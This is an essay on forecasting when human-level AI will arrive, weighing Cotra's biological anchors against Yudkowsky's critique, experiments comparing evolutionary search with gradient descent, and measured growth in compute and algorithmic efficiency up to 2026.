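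Forecasters can also keep Cotra's way of dividing up the problem without using biology. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced its biological anchors with his own estimates of how much computation AI would require. The essay describes estimating that requirement as the hard part of the problem and says Cotra got it seriously wrong.

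### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's most general objection to biological anchors is an analogy with electrical power. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. His character thinks a forecast based on computation is equally bad, and that people see the problem with power only because they know how differently brains and chips use it. He says they don't know how a brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will use it, so they imagine that the two amounts should match.

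In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that he would study power consumption if AI had improved steadily as machines used more power for useful work. Machines would also have to have shown roughly insect-like abilities when they used about as much power as an insect, and begun recognising images and speech just as their consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thinks computation has a record like this. He also sees more reason to expect scientists to roughly match the brain's efficiency in using computation than its efficiency in using energy.

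The analogy fails more completely as an objection to upper bounds. A computer that carries out the same steps as a brain gets the same result, and the number of steps does not depend on what the computer is made of, though the energy needed does. All the plants and algae on Earth capture roughly 10^14 watts, or about 2 × 10^30 joules over 600 million years. BlueGene/L would have needed more than ten thousand times that much energy to perform 10^43 operations. The energy that living things used is therefore not an upper bound on the energy engineers would need, but the number of operations is an upper bound on the computation they would need, as long as it includes every step that matters.

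Yudkowsky's analogy is a much stronger objection to the evolutionary estimate when the estimate is used as a best guess. Engineers who don't copy evolution's steps could need almost any number of their own, so counting evolution's steps more carefully would not improve the guess. Karnofsky nearly agrees. He considers it reasonable to reject 10^43 as a median, but he can't see how the figure could be irrelevant, because people should be able to use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

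### Between evolution and a single brain

For readers who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests two anchors: the computation evolution used to produce brains as the upper one, and the computation one brain uses as the lower. He supposes that AI researchers have a computer of unlimited speed. In 1960, the most efficient way they knew to produce a mind might have been an enormous evolutionary tournament among programs, requiring 10^43 operations. By 2021 they knew about gradient descent, which he credits with bringing the requirement ten orders of magnitude closer to the lower anchor. He expects later discoveries to reduce it further.

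One reader replied that Cotra's model already works this way. The lifetime anchor is near the low end of its range of compute estimates and the evolution anchor is at the high end, with most of the probability between them. Cotra also assumes that the computation required will fall as algorithms improve.

Yudkowsky's ten orders of magnitude would put the requirement at 10^33 operations, close to the median from the even distribution. The match doesn't confirm that distribution, because he chose his number with hindsight and did not derive it.

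He also advises against using the picture to calculate a date, and we can see why from his own numbers. Ten orders of magnitude in the 61 years from 1960 to 2021 is about one every six years. Moravec's price trend adds another every six or seven years, so together they close the gap by one order of magnitude about every 3.2 years. The largest training runs of 2021 used about 10^24 operations, nine orders of magnitude below 10^33. Closing that gap would take about 29 years, until 2050, the date for which Yudkowsky ridiculed Cotra's report. A hundredfold increase in spending would bring that date forward by six years, and a single discovery could bring it forward by decades. Yudkowsky points out that some researchers may already know of such a discovery and have told nobody.

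He calls the whole picture a clever argument for people who are going to make this mistake anyway. It does help them avoid assuming that the best method of the day will always be the best. But it leaves out something we can learn about what evolution did from the size of the genome.

### A search for learners

"OpenPhil" explains that the evolutionary estimate was too high because gradient descent takes less computation than evolutionary search. This assumes that both do the same job, but Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that evolution's job was different. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes (Erdil's figure is 400), which makes it more than 100,000 times too small to store them all. It can specify at most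 the brain's general structure, some instincts and a way of learning.

On this view, evolution designed a learner, and each animal's experience then trained it. Erdil estimates that this training takes 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, using the same kind of calculation that Cotra used for a person growing up. This learning within one lifetime is the closest counterpart of gradient descent, and it takes about 18 to 20 orders of magnitude less computation than 10^43 FLOP.

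A reader could have made the same argument in 2006. Biologists had published a draft of the human genome in 2001, and rough counts of synapses were much older. Baum's *What Is Thought?*, the 2004 book that estimated how many creatures have lived, also emphasised how compact the genome is compared with what the brain can do. Anyone who combined these facts had reason to doubt 10^43 without having to predict anything about neural networks.

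Steven Byrnes developed the point in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome to the code that programmers write for a learning system, a childhood to the training run, and an adult to the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution in this comparison. He thinks they will design the learning algorithm directly, as people have done in similar cases. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't breed generations of flying machines. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms themselves. AlphaStar, for example, combined many learning techniques, and people wrote all of them, except perhaps for the values of some adjustable settings.

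Byrnes also explains that automated search works well for programs that are quick to run but too complicated for anyone to write, such as a program that labels photographs, which a computer can test thousands of times a second. It is less suited to learning algorithms, because their principles can be fairly simple, while testing one may take weeks on a large cluster of computers. Evolution could test a design only over the life of an animal. He adds that early humans faced a further obstacle, since nobody gained by sharing ideas until others were listening, or by listening until others had ideas to share. AI programmers can start with the ideas of a whole culture.

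On rough numbers, human designers could need far less computation than an evolutionary search. If one test of a learning algorithm takes a childhood's worth of computation at Moravec's 1988 rate, 10^43 operations would be enough for 10^21 tests. Designers who needed a thousand full tests would use 10^25 operations. Counting the designers' own thinking would add only about 10^29 operations, assuming 100,000 researchers worked for 30 years with brains running at 10^15 FLOP/s.

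The thousand tests and the idea that people can work out the design at all are both assumptions, though. In a later exchange about Cotra's lifetime anchor, Byrnes agreed that if the brain's learning algorithm were hopelessly complicated, engineers would have to search for it automatically. Erdil gives a reason to think evolution's design may be hard to match. In late 2024 he observed that leading AI systems used at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, but had not become superhuman overall, and inferred that the brain still had better algorithms for some tasks. He expected these to be mainly perception and movement, which natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve. Language and abstract reasoning are much more recent, so engineers may have to repeat far less of evolution's work for those abilities than the total of 10^43 implies.

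## Experiments comparing evolutionary search with gradient descent, 2017 to 2026

Both sides of the dispute assume that gradient descent needs far less computation than evolutionary search, and Yudkowsky credited it with reducing the computation by ten orders of magnitude. Researchers began to measure the difference on large networks in 2017. They found that evolutionary search needed from less than one to about 90,000 times as much computation as gradient descent. The ratio depends mainly on whether the gradient method can calculate the slope of the error exactly or has to estimate it from trial runs.

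### Games and simulated robots

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. They used an evolution strategy, which makes many copies of one network and adds a small random change to every parameter of each copy. The program scores each copy on the task, then moves the original network towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Because each update averages over all the copies, it is closer to a rough estimate of the gradient than to natural selection.

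"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" (2017) compared an evolution strategy with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and uses backpropagation to make the successful ones more likely. On 51 Atari games, the evolution strategy did better than A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, on 23 and worse on 28. It typically needed three to ten times as much play to match A3C, but about the same total computation, because it did not use backpropagation or have to learn to predict future scores.

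The robot networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. To match a method called TRPO, the evolution strategy needed 0.3 times as much simulated experience on a swimming task and 7.9 times as much on a walking task. It took ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores to learn to make a simulated humanoid walk, compared with 11 hours on 18 cores. The faster run used more computation in total, 240 core-hours compared with about 200.

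The ratios are close to one because reinforcement learning can't calculate the slope exactly through a video game. It has to estimate the slope from trial runs, as the evolution strategy does, and its estimate becomes noisier as the games get longer, while the evolution strategy's does not. These experiments therefore don't test the advantage that gradient descent has when it can calculate the slope exactly.

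*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a genetic algorithm, which is closer to natural selection. In each generation, the algorithm scored about 1,000 networks, kept the best 20 and made mutated copies of them, without combining parents or estimating a gradient. The networks had more than four million parameters. The algorithm beat DQN, an older gradient-based method, on six of 13 Atari games, with a fifth of the computation.

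Some of these games were surprisingly easy. Such and colleagues beat DQN on three of the 13 games by just generating networks at random and keeping the best one. On two games the genetic algorithm overtook DQN in its first generation, before any selection had taken place. Humanoid walking was harder, and the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy to reach a slightly worse result, although the network had only about 167,000 parameters.

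### When the slope is exact

*On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) compared the two methods on a task where backpropagation can calculate the slope. A network with 3,274,634 parameters learned to recognise handwritten digits. At each step, the evolution strategy's estimate of the slope was compared with the exact slope for the same 50 images. With 10,000 altered copies of the network per step, the correlation between the estimated and exact slopes was 3.9 percent. The network still learned to classify 97.0 percent of the test images correctly in 2,000 steps, compared with 98.7 percent for gradient descent.

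Testing larger populations directly would have taken too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues ran gradient descent and added random noise to the exact slope until the correlation fell to the level they wanted to study. With noise matched to 10,000 copies, the learning curve was almost identical to the evolution strategy's. A correlation of 20 percent was enough to nearly match ordinary gradient descent after 40,000 steps, and the evolution strategy needed about 274,000 copies per step to reach that correlation. Calculating one gradient takes about as much computation as three evaluations, so the evolution strategy would need about 90,000 times as much computation per step to nearly match gradient descent.

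A formula for smooth error functions gives nearly the same correlations:

correlation ≈ √(*n* / (*n* + *d*))

Here *n* is the number of random directions tested and *d* is the number of parameters. Salimans and colleagues tested each direction with two copies of the network, adding a random change to one and subtracting it from the other. If the digit experiment did the same, 10,000 copies tested 5,000 directions, for which the formula gives 3.9 percent, and 274,000 copies tested 137,000, for which it gives 20 percent. The accuracy of the estimated slope therefore depended on the number of parameters, as theory predicts. But the network learned without an accurate estimate, and 274,000 is only a twelfth of its number of parameters.

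### Thirty copies of a language model

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 copies per step to fine-tune language models, which means giving already trained models further training on a particular task. The task, called Countdown, is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. If every model needed one copy for every twelve parameters, a language model with seven billion parameters would need almost 600 million copies per step.

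Their seven models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. With the same number of evaluations, the evolution strategy raised average accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, while two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, raised it by 17.9 points and about 21 points. The evolution strategy usually matched their accuracy with less than a fifth as many evaluations. It did better even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO separately for each model and used the same settings for every run of the evolution strategy. As with the Atari games, however, the comparison is with methods that have to learn from scores.

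Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the method faster on graphics processors (GPUs). They built each random change to a large table of parameters by multiplying two much thinner tables, which lets one GPU evaluate many altered copies of the model at once. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. With the same time and hardware, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35 percent on Countdown when trained this way and 23 percent when trained with GRPO.

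Part of that lead came from the choice of model. It was a recurrent network, which needs little memory for each answer, so the evolution strategy could generate 1,024 answers at a time on one GPU while GRPO could generate only 64. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally well. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, later used one evaluation per random direction instead of two. Given equal training time, this improved the results in eleven of fourteen tests, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and made none significantly worse.

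### Why so few copies can be enough

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that a model could keep improving even when all 30 altered copies were worse than the original. They explain this by splitting each random change into two parts, one along the direction of steepest improvement and one in directions that don't help.

Call the size of the helpful part *u*. It can be positive or negative, and a copy's score compared with the other copies' is roughly proportional to it. When the program weights each change by its relative score, it multiplies *u* by *u*. The product is never negative, so the helpful parts add up. The other parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel out, so averaging *N* copies makes them smaller by a factor of √*N*. For a model with *d* parameters, the ratio of useless to useful movement in one step is about

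√(*d* / *N*) = √(7,000,000,000 / 30) ≈ 15,000.

All the copies can be worse than the original because random changes to billions of parameters are almost exactly the same size, so each copy loses about the same amount of performance by moving that far from a good setting. The remaining differences between their scores still indicate which direction is better. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the model a short distance towards the best copy alone, but it improved less than when they used the average. Smaller random changes produced some copies that were better than the original, but training made less progress because noise hid the small differences in score.

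A model can move 15,000 units uselessly for each useful unit without much harm if most directions hardly affect its performance. Salimans and colleagues gave a simple example of how parameters can outnumber the directions that matter. Giving a model every input twice doubles its parameters but makes the problem no harder.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) reviews evidence that only a few directions of change matter in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often works when researchers restrict it to a small, randomly chosen part of the space of possible changes, and one team taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters. The paper itself argues that many parameter settings close to a pretrained model's do well on particular tasks, so a random change has a reasonable chance of moving the model towards one.

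The number of copies needed also depends on how much information each score contains. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a single mirrored pair can be enough when the score measures the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. When the score only records whether an answer was right, the method may need about 30 copies, because comparisons among fewer copies rarely provide a usable signal.

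*Hyper-ES* (2026) disputes that evolution strategies work well on models this large, and argues that the useless movement accumulates until training becomes ineffective and unstable. Random steps partly cancel, so 500 of them add up to only about 22 times the length of one step, while 500 useful steps in the same direction would add up to 500 times. The ratio of useless to useful movement would fall from 15,000 to about 700, so nearly all the movement would still be useless. *Hyper-ES* proposes searching only among combinations of directions already known to reduce the error. The runs by Dailey and colleagues show that the simpler method can keep working for 500 steps on two puzzles, but not whether it would work in much longer training.

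### Starting from random weights

The Countdown results leave out most of the computation used to produce the model. Before Qiu and colleagues made their first random change, gradient descent had trained each model on an enormous amount of text, and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve 31 percent of the puzzles. The small number of copies therefore shows that evolutionary search can improve a trained model with little computation, but not that it could produce one from random weights with so little.

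Sarkar and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They trained a language model with six layers of width 256 from scratch to predict text one character at a time, using up to 1,048,576 altered copies per step. With the largest population, its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data. The evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours to train. A population of two did much worse, although two evaluations per step can be enough for fine-tuning.

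The ratio of 180 probably makes evolution look too efficient. The two networks had different designs, and the transformer used plain gradient descent, which usually trains transformers less well than the more elaborate versions developers prefer. GPU-hours can also greatly understate the difference in the number of operations. If each copy processed only one sequence of text, the evolution strategy made over a million forward passes per step. Gradient descent processed 16 sequences per step, equivalent to about 48 forward passes, so by this count the ratio was at least 20,000. A GPU that works on only 16 short sequences at a time is mostly idle, which would explain the gap between the two ratios.

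| Experiment | Task | Network | Compared with | Relative cost of evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and colleagues | Atari games | Over a million parameters in the largest | A3C | About 1 in computation |
| Such and colleagues | Atari games | Over 4 million parameters | DQN | 0.2 in computation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Recognising digits | 3.3 million parameters | Gradient descent with exact slopes | About 90,000 in computation per step |
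| Qiu and colleagues | Countdown, with trained models | 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | PPO and GRPO | Usually under 0.2 in evaluations |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Predicting text from scratch | Six layers of width 256 | Gradient descent on a transformer | 180 in GPU-hours |

Small populations can sometimes work when training starts from random weights too. Dailey and colleagues trained a 60,000-parameter network to recognise digits, using only 16 copies of the network per step. They did not compare the amount of computation used with what gradient descent would need, and recognising digits is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning.

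### Searching for designs

All of these experiments adjust the parameters of a network that people designed. Natural selection produced the design of a learner, so experiments that evolve learning algorithms are a closer comparison.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a Google project that began with empty programs. Each had three parts, for setting up memory, making predictions and learning from examples. Evolution filled these parts with basic mathematical operations by making random changes and keeping the programs that performed best. The search used no gradients itself, but on artificial problems it discovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, much as natural selection produced animals that learn.

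The search was difficult because useful programs were rare. The project's researchers reported that for a trivial task, as few as one program in 10^12 might be good. Their system could test about 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, so finding a good one by chance, without building on partial successes, would take a core about three years on average.

People had also made the problem easier by choosing the three-part structure, the available operations and small test problems. In other runs, *AutoML-Zero* started from a known learning algorithm, and evolution adapted it to the task. For example, when the task called for faster learning, evolution made the learning steps gradually smaller.

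AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses much more prior knowledge. It keeps a population of programs, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an automatic test scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). AlphaEvolve's developers said that thousands of samples from a language model were enough, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that also used one, had needed millions. They attributed part of the improvement to better language models, which can propose sensible changes to whole programs.

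The drop from a trillion random programs to a few thousand informed ones suggests how much prior knowledge can shorten a search. It doesn't show how much computation was avoided, because the systems worked on different problems and needed very different amounts of computation per candidate. Suppose that testing one AutoML-Zero program takes a million operations, so that testing a trillion takes 10^18. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a program of 1,000 word fragments. Writing 5,000 such programs would therefore also take about 10^18 operations, not counting the tests or the model's training.

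Comparing evolutionary search with repeated sampling by the number of candidates each produces can mislead, even when both use the same language model. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) instead measured how much text the models processed, in tokens. One evolutionary proposal used 4.6 to 7.2 times as many tokens as one fresh sample, partly because the prompts were longer and some proposals needed more than one call to the model. Evolution won less often when the methods had equal token budgets than when they produced equal numbers of candidates. But it was still improving after repeated sampling had levelled off, so a larger budget would probably have favoured it more.

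AlphaEvolve also got the knowledge that shortens its search from a language model, which gradient descent had trained on text and code written by people, so it did not have to evolve that knowledge. The model does roughly the job that Turing gave to his experimenter, and natural selection had nothing comparable.

### The factor nobody has measured

None of these experiments evolved general intelligence, so none of them measures how much Cotra's evolutionary total of 10^41 FLOP should fall. Adjusting the total by the ratios from the digit experiment or the Atari games is not justified, because both ratios compare ways of setting a network's parameters, not ways of searching for the design of a learner. Dividing by the digit experiment's ratio of 90,000 would lower the total to about 10^36 FLOP, while the Atari ratio would leave it unchanged.

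AutoML-Zero is closer to what evolution did, but its tasks were tiny. Nobody knows how fast the number of candidates would grow as the required ability increased from classifying small images to human reasoning. Yudkowsky's ten orders of magnitude could be right, but that ratio is more than 100,000 times larger than any found in these experiments.

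## How the forecasts stand against the record, 2020 to 2026

Cotra assumed in 2020 that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a fixed task every two to three years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky tested this assumption on the past. If algorithms improve at a steady rate, someone with old methods should be able to match a newer system by using more computation, and could calculate from that rate how much more they need.

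He applied this to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. The computation needed would have halved about once in those two years, so a design from before 2017 should have matched GPT-2 with about twice the computation. He also applied it to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The computation needed would have halved three or four times in the preceding ten years, so the methods of 2006 should have reached professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. By the same reasoning, the methods of 2006 should have been able to do anything deep learning could do in 2021, given about fifty times the computation.

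Yudkowsky thought these consequences discredited the assumption. "OpenPhil" protests that its model fits the past very well. When Yudkowsky's character asks how, he writes a note instead of an answer, admitting that he can't predict what "OpenPhil" would say.

Cotra gave her own answer in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. She defined the computation a task requires in a given year as the amount an imaginary team would use in its cheapest successful plan. The team is about the size of AlphaGo's, starts work that year, has two to five years, and can buy unlimited computation at that year's prices. She thought such a team could have matched GPT-2 a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, but she wasn't sure of the ratios.

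Under this definition, the literal tests don't refute her, because the team can invent new methods along the way. With enormous computers, researchers who started in 2006 might have discovered by 2011 how to train deep networks. But nobody can observe what an imaginary team would have discovered, so the definition makes her rate of progress very hard to check. Kokotajlo, who defended her model in the same discussion, thought ordinary progress was probably slower than her rate and occasional breakthroughs much faster. He expected the average to be faster than her rate, but in a way that was "really hard to predict".

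### Old programs on fast computers

Chess is easier to test than Go or language, because people can still run the old programs. Christiano commissioned such a test, and a commenter who was apparently Christiano reported the results in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The test compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, from 2016. Later versions of Stockfish use a neural network, so using version 8 kept training computation out of the comparison.

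The modern program could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the computation that Fritz used. Over 21 years, that means the computation needed to win halved every 3.7 years, more slowly than Cotra assumed. Cheaper hardware made a much larger difference, since a modern computer could have won for less than a thousandth of what Fritz's team spent on computation.

The result changes if the target is the playing strength of 2015. The commenter thought the old program basically couldn't reach that strength on any computer. Another participant, Charlie Steiner, explained that a fixed chess program gains less and less from each increase in computation. So the same two programs give a ratio of fifty at the 1995 standard and no usable ratio at the 2015 standard.

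Yudkowsky's tests start from the performance of modern systems. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked similar questions in the discussion. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the search method of traditional chess programs, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable increase in computation. She also asked whether a chatbot like Eliza, a 1960s program that followed simple scripted rules, could compete with GPT-3 however large it was made.

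Mark Xu suggested a model that fits both results. Each algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and beyond it the returns diminish steeply. A new algorithm may be only slightly better where the old one still works well, and its main advantage is that it keeps improving at scales where the old one has levelled off. Shulman added that new algorithms work poorly on old hardware, which he took as evidence that much software research consists of learning to exploit faster computers. If they are right, a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress combines effects that depend on how much computation people have.

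### Gains that grow with computation

In 2025 researchers tested this on language models by measuring compute efficiency gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this gain as the factor by which an innovation reduces the training computation needed for a given level of ability. Multiplying the gain by the physical computation gives what forecasters call effective compute. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP with a method ten times as efficient as the old one counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

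An influential 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues put the gain in the algorithmic efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced it. They trained small transformers, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Other researchers' estimates for untested inventions added less than a factor of ten, so Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than a factor of 100 for small models.

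They also trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. An LSTM is a recurrent network, of the kind that led language modelling before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending both trends to the training runs typical of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

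This supports Yudkowsky's argument about GPT-2. At Cotra's rate, a recurrent network should have needed twice the computation, but this evidence suggests it would have needed dozens of times as much. Two earlier estimates that Gundlach and colleagues cite, 60 times and 20 to 50 times, also support this. At one halving every two and a half years, a 77-fold reduction would take almost 16 years, but one new design provided it. Cotra can still reply that her imaginary team might have invented the transformer.

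At the scale of 2023 models, the extrapolated advantage of transformers over LSTMs is 352-fold. The discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can account for. That total is only about a seventh of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain, and it depends on extrapolating from tiny models across many orders of magnitude.

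This result also means that efficiency can appear to improve even when nobody invents anything. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. The paper uses an estimate that the computation in notable training runs grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, or about 4,750 over six years. The measured advantage over the old method would grow almost thirteenfold in that time, but someone who used the new method as the baseline would measure no progress.

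### The error in Cotra's date

According to Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. By 2026, most people in the debate expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In a retrospective that year on the same site, Alexander asks how a forecast with such good premises could be about twenty years late.

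Alexander relies on John Crox, who in 2025 used measurements from Epoch AI to compare the actual growth of AI with the assumptions in a later model by Tom Davidson. In 2023, Davidson built on Cotra's work by letting AI speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The table gives the yearly growth factors that Alexander quotes for Cotra and Davidson together, except that the forecast for physical computation is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

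| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Over six years, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2,200 at the forecast rate and about 1.5 million at the measured rate, so the forecast is too low by a factor of nearly 700. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale.

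Alexander says that, on Cotra's estimates, the AI of 2020 was about twelve orders of magnitude short of human level. Growth at a constant 3.6 times a year would close that gap in about 2042. (Cotra's own median was later because she expected spending to grow more slowly after the first few years.) Correcting only the estimate for algorithms brings the date forward to 2033, correcting only the estimate for physical computation brings it to 2038, and correcting both brings it to about 2032. The large effect of the algorithmic correction agrees with Alexander's judgment that one badly estimated parameter spoiled the forecast.

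He adds that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters the new measurements, but the new growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached 2030 by also estimating how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. That makes the corrected model's agreement with opinion in 2026 less impressive, because its inputs now include a judgment about how capable recent AI is.

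Cotra's main source on algorithms found a halving time of 16 months for an image-recognition task, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this to 1.3, but even if she hadn't, more than two thirds of her error would have remained on a logarithmic scale. Alexander explains that the task had become easy by 2019, and later research found much faster progress on tasks at the edge of what AI can do. Her low figure was reasonable for small models, where Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100 times over eleven years, or at most 1.5 times a year. But the date of human-level AI depends on progress in the largest models.

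*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree closely with the measured rate. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model to a given performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed a factor of about four a year, or a halving every six months. A study of the prices customers pay to use AI models gave a factor of three, or a halving every seven and a half months. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because one figure is a guess and another is based on prices.

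Some critics had doubted Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress before the results came in. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her complicated model depended mostly on an assumption that hardware would keep improving, and warned in passing that her forecast for algorithms was shaky too. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data than Cotra, predicted faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities such as the rate of that progress. A range of values would have given more probability to early dates. Alexander points out that the model gave AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving as early as the median forecast of 2026.

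David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the retrospective, found a different problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, based partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of her comparisons had nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have produced much the same estimate twenty years earlier or later.

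Cotra's model starts from the estimate for 2020 and assumes algorithms improve from there. If the comparisons describe human engineering in general, there is no reason to tie the estimate to that year. At Cotra's rate of improvement, moving the starting point by twenty years changes the requirement by a factor of about 250. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the same move changes it by more than nine orders of magnitude. Correcting the rate makes the unsupported starting date a much larger source of uncertainty. Alexander was surprised by the point and asked whether everyone else had missed it.

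The reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong disputes his view that the forecast failed because of one parameter. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to letting models do more computation while they work on an answer (test-time compute). By its estimate, GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress continued anyway, from a source that Cotra's model did not include. The reply describes this as a smaller change than the move from recurrent networks to transformers, but still the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had warned about.

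Alexander treats test-time compute as a change in the trend too small to explain an error of this size. One reader of the LessWrong reply agreed, and thought that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress almost free, but that using much more of it soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. Neither side has measured how much of the progress since 2024 came from test-time compute. If a large part did, correcting the estimate of training compute growth cannot fully explain why AI reached its present abilities so early.

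Alexander notes that the highest and lowest biological anchors roughly cancel, so Cotra could have dropped them and kept almost the same date. The LessWrong reply counters by comparing Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast allows for the return of Christ at one extreme and generous aliens at the other. Those possibilities might cancel too, but a prime minister would still doubt the rest of the forecast. The comparison is a fair criticism of how Cotra chose her range, but it doesn't show that her middle anchors were wrong.

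### Training runs between the anchors

The largest published estimate for a training run in 2025 is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The table compares this with the figures that forecasters derived from biology.

| Biological figure | FLOP | Compared with 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| One childhood at Moravec's 1988 rate | 10^22 | 50,000 times smaller |
| One childhood at Cotra's central rate | 10^24 | 500 times smaller |
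| Lifetime anchor, median | 10^28 | 20 times larger |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20,000 times larger |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million times larger |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 200 trillion times larger |

On a logarithmic scale, the run is about 16 percent of the way from Cotra's estimate for one childhood, 10^24 FLOP, to her estimate for the history of animal life, 10^41 FLOP. If physical computation kept growing by 3.6 times a year, the largest run of 2026 would take about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still much closer to the childhood estimate.

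Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, so a fairer comparison adjusts for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, five years of progress multiplies effective compute by about 240, which turns 5 × 10^26 FLOP into 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is twelve times the median of her lifetime anchor. The short-horizon anchor is still about 80 times larger, and the evolution anchor is 800 billion times larger. The adjustment is rough because the measured rate of progress depends on the scale and the baseline.

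The implications of these ratios depend on whether the resulting systems count as human-level, which people still dispute in late 2026. Cotra's standard was an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which the economy does not yet show. Alexander wrote in early 2026 as if human-level AI had not yet arrived. But the systems do a growing amount of skilled work. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For a model it tested in March 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks.

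If these systems count as human-level AI, engineers built it with about fourteen orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor, before any adjustment for algorithms. Yudkowsky's allowance of ten orders of magnitude for gradient descent would also have been too small, since it lowers his figure of 10^43 only to 10^33. If they don't count, the record shows only that runs of this size have not been enough with the methods developers used. The requirement could still be several orders of magnitude higher, but the record provides no evidence that it is as high as 10^41.

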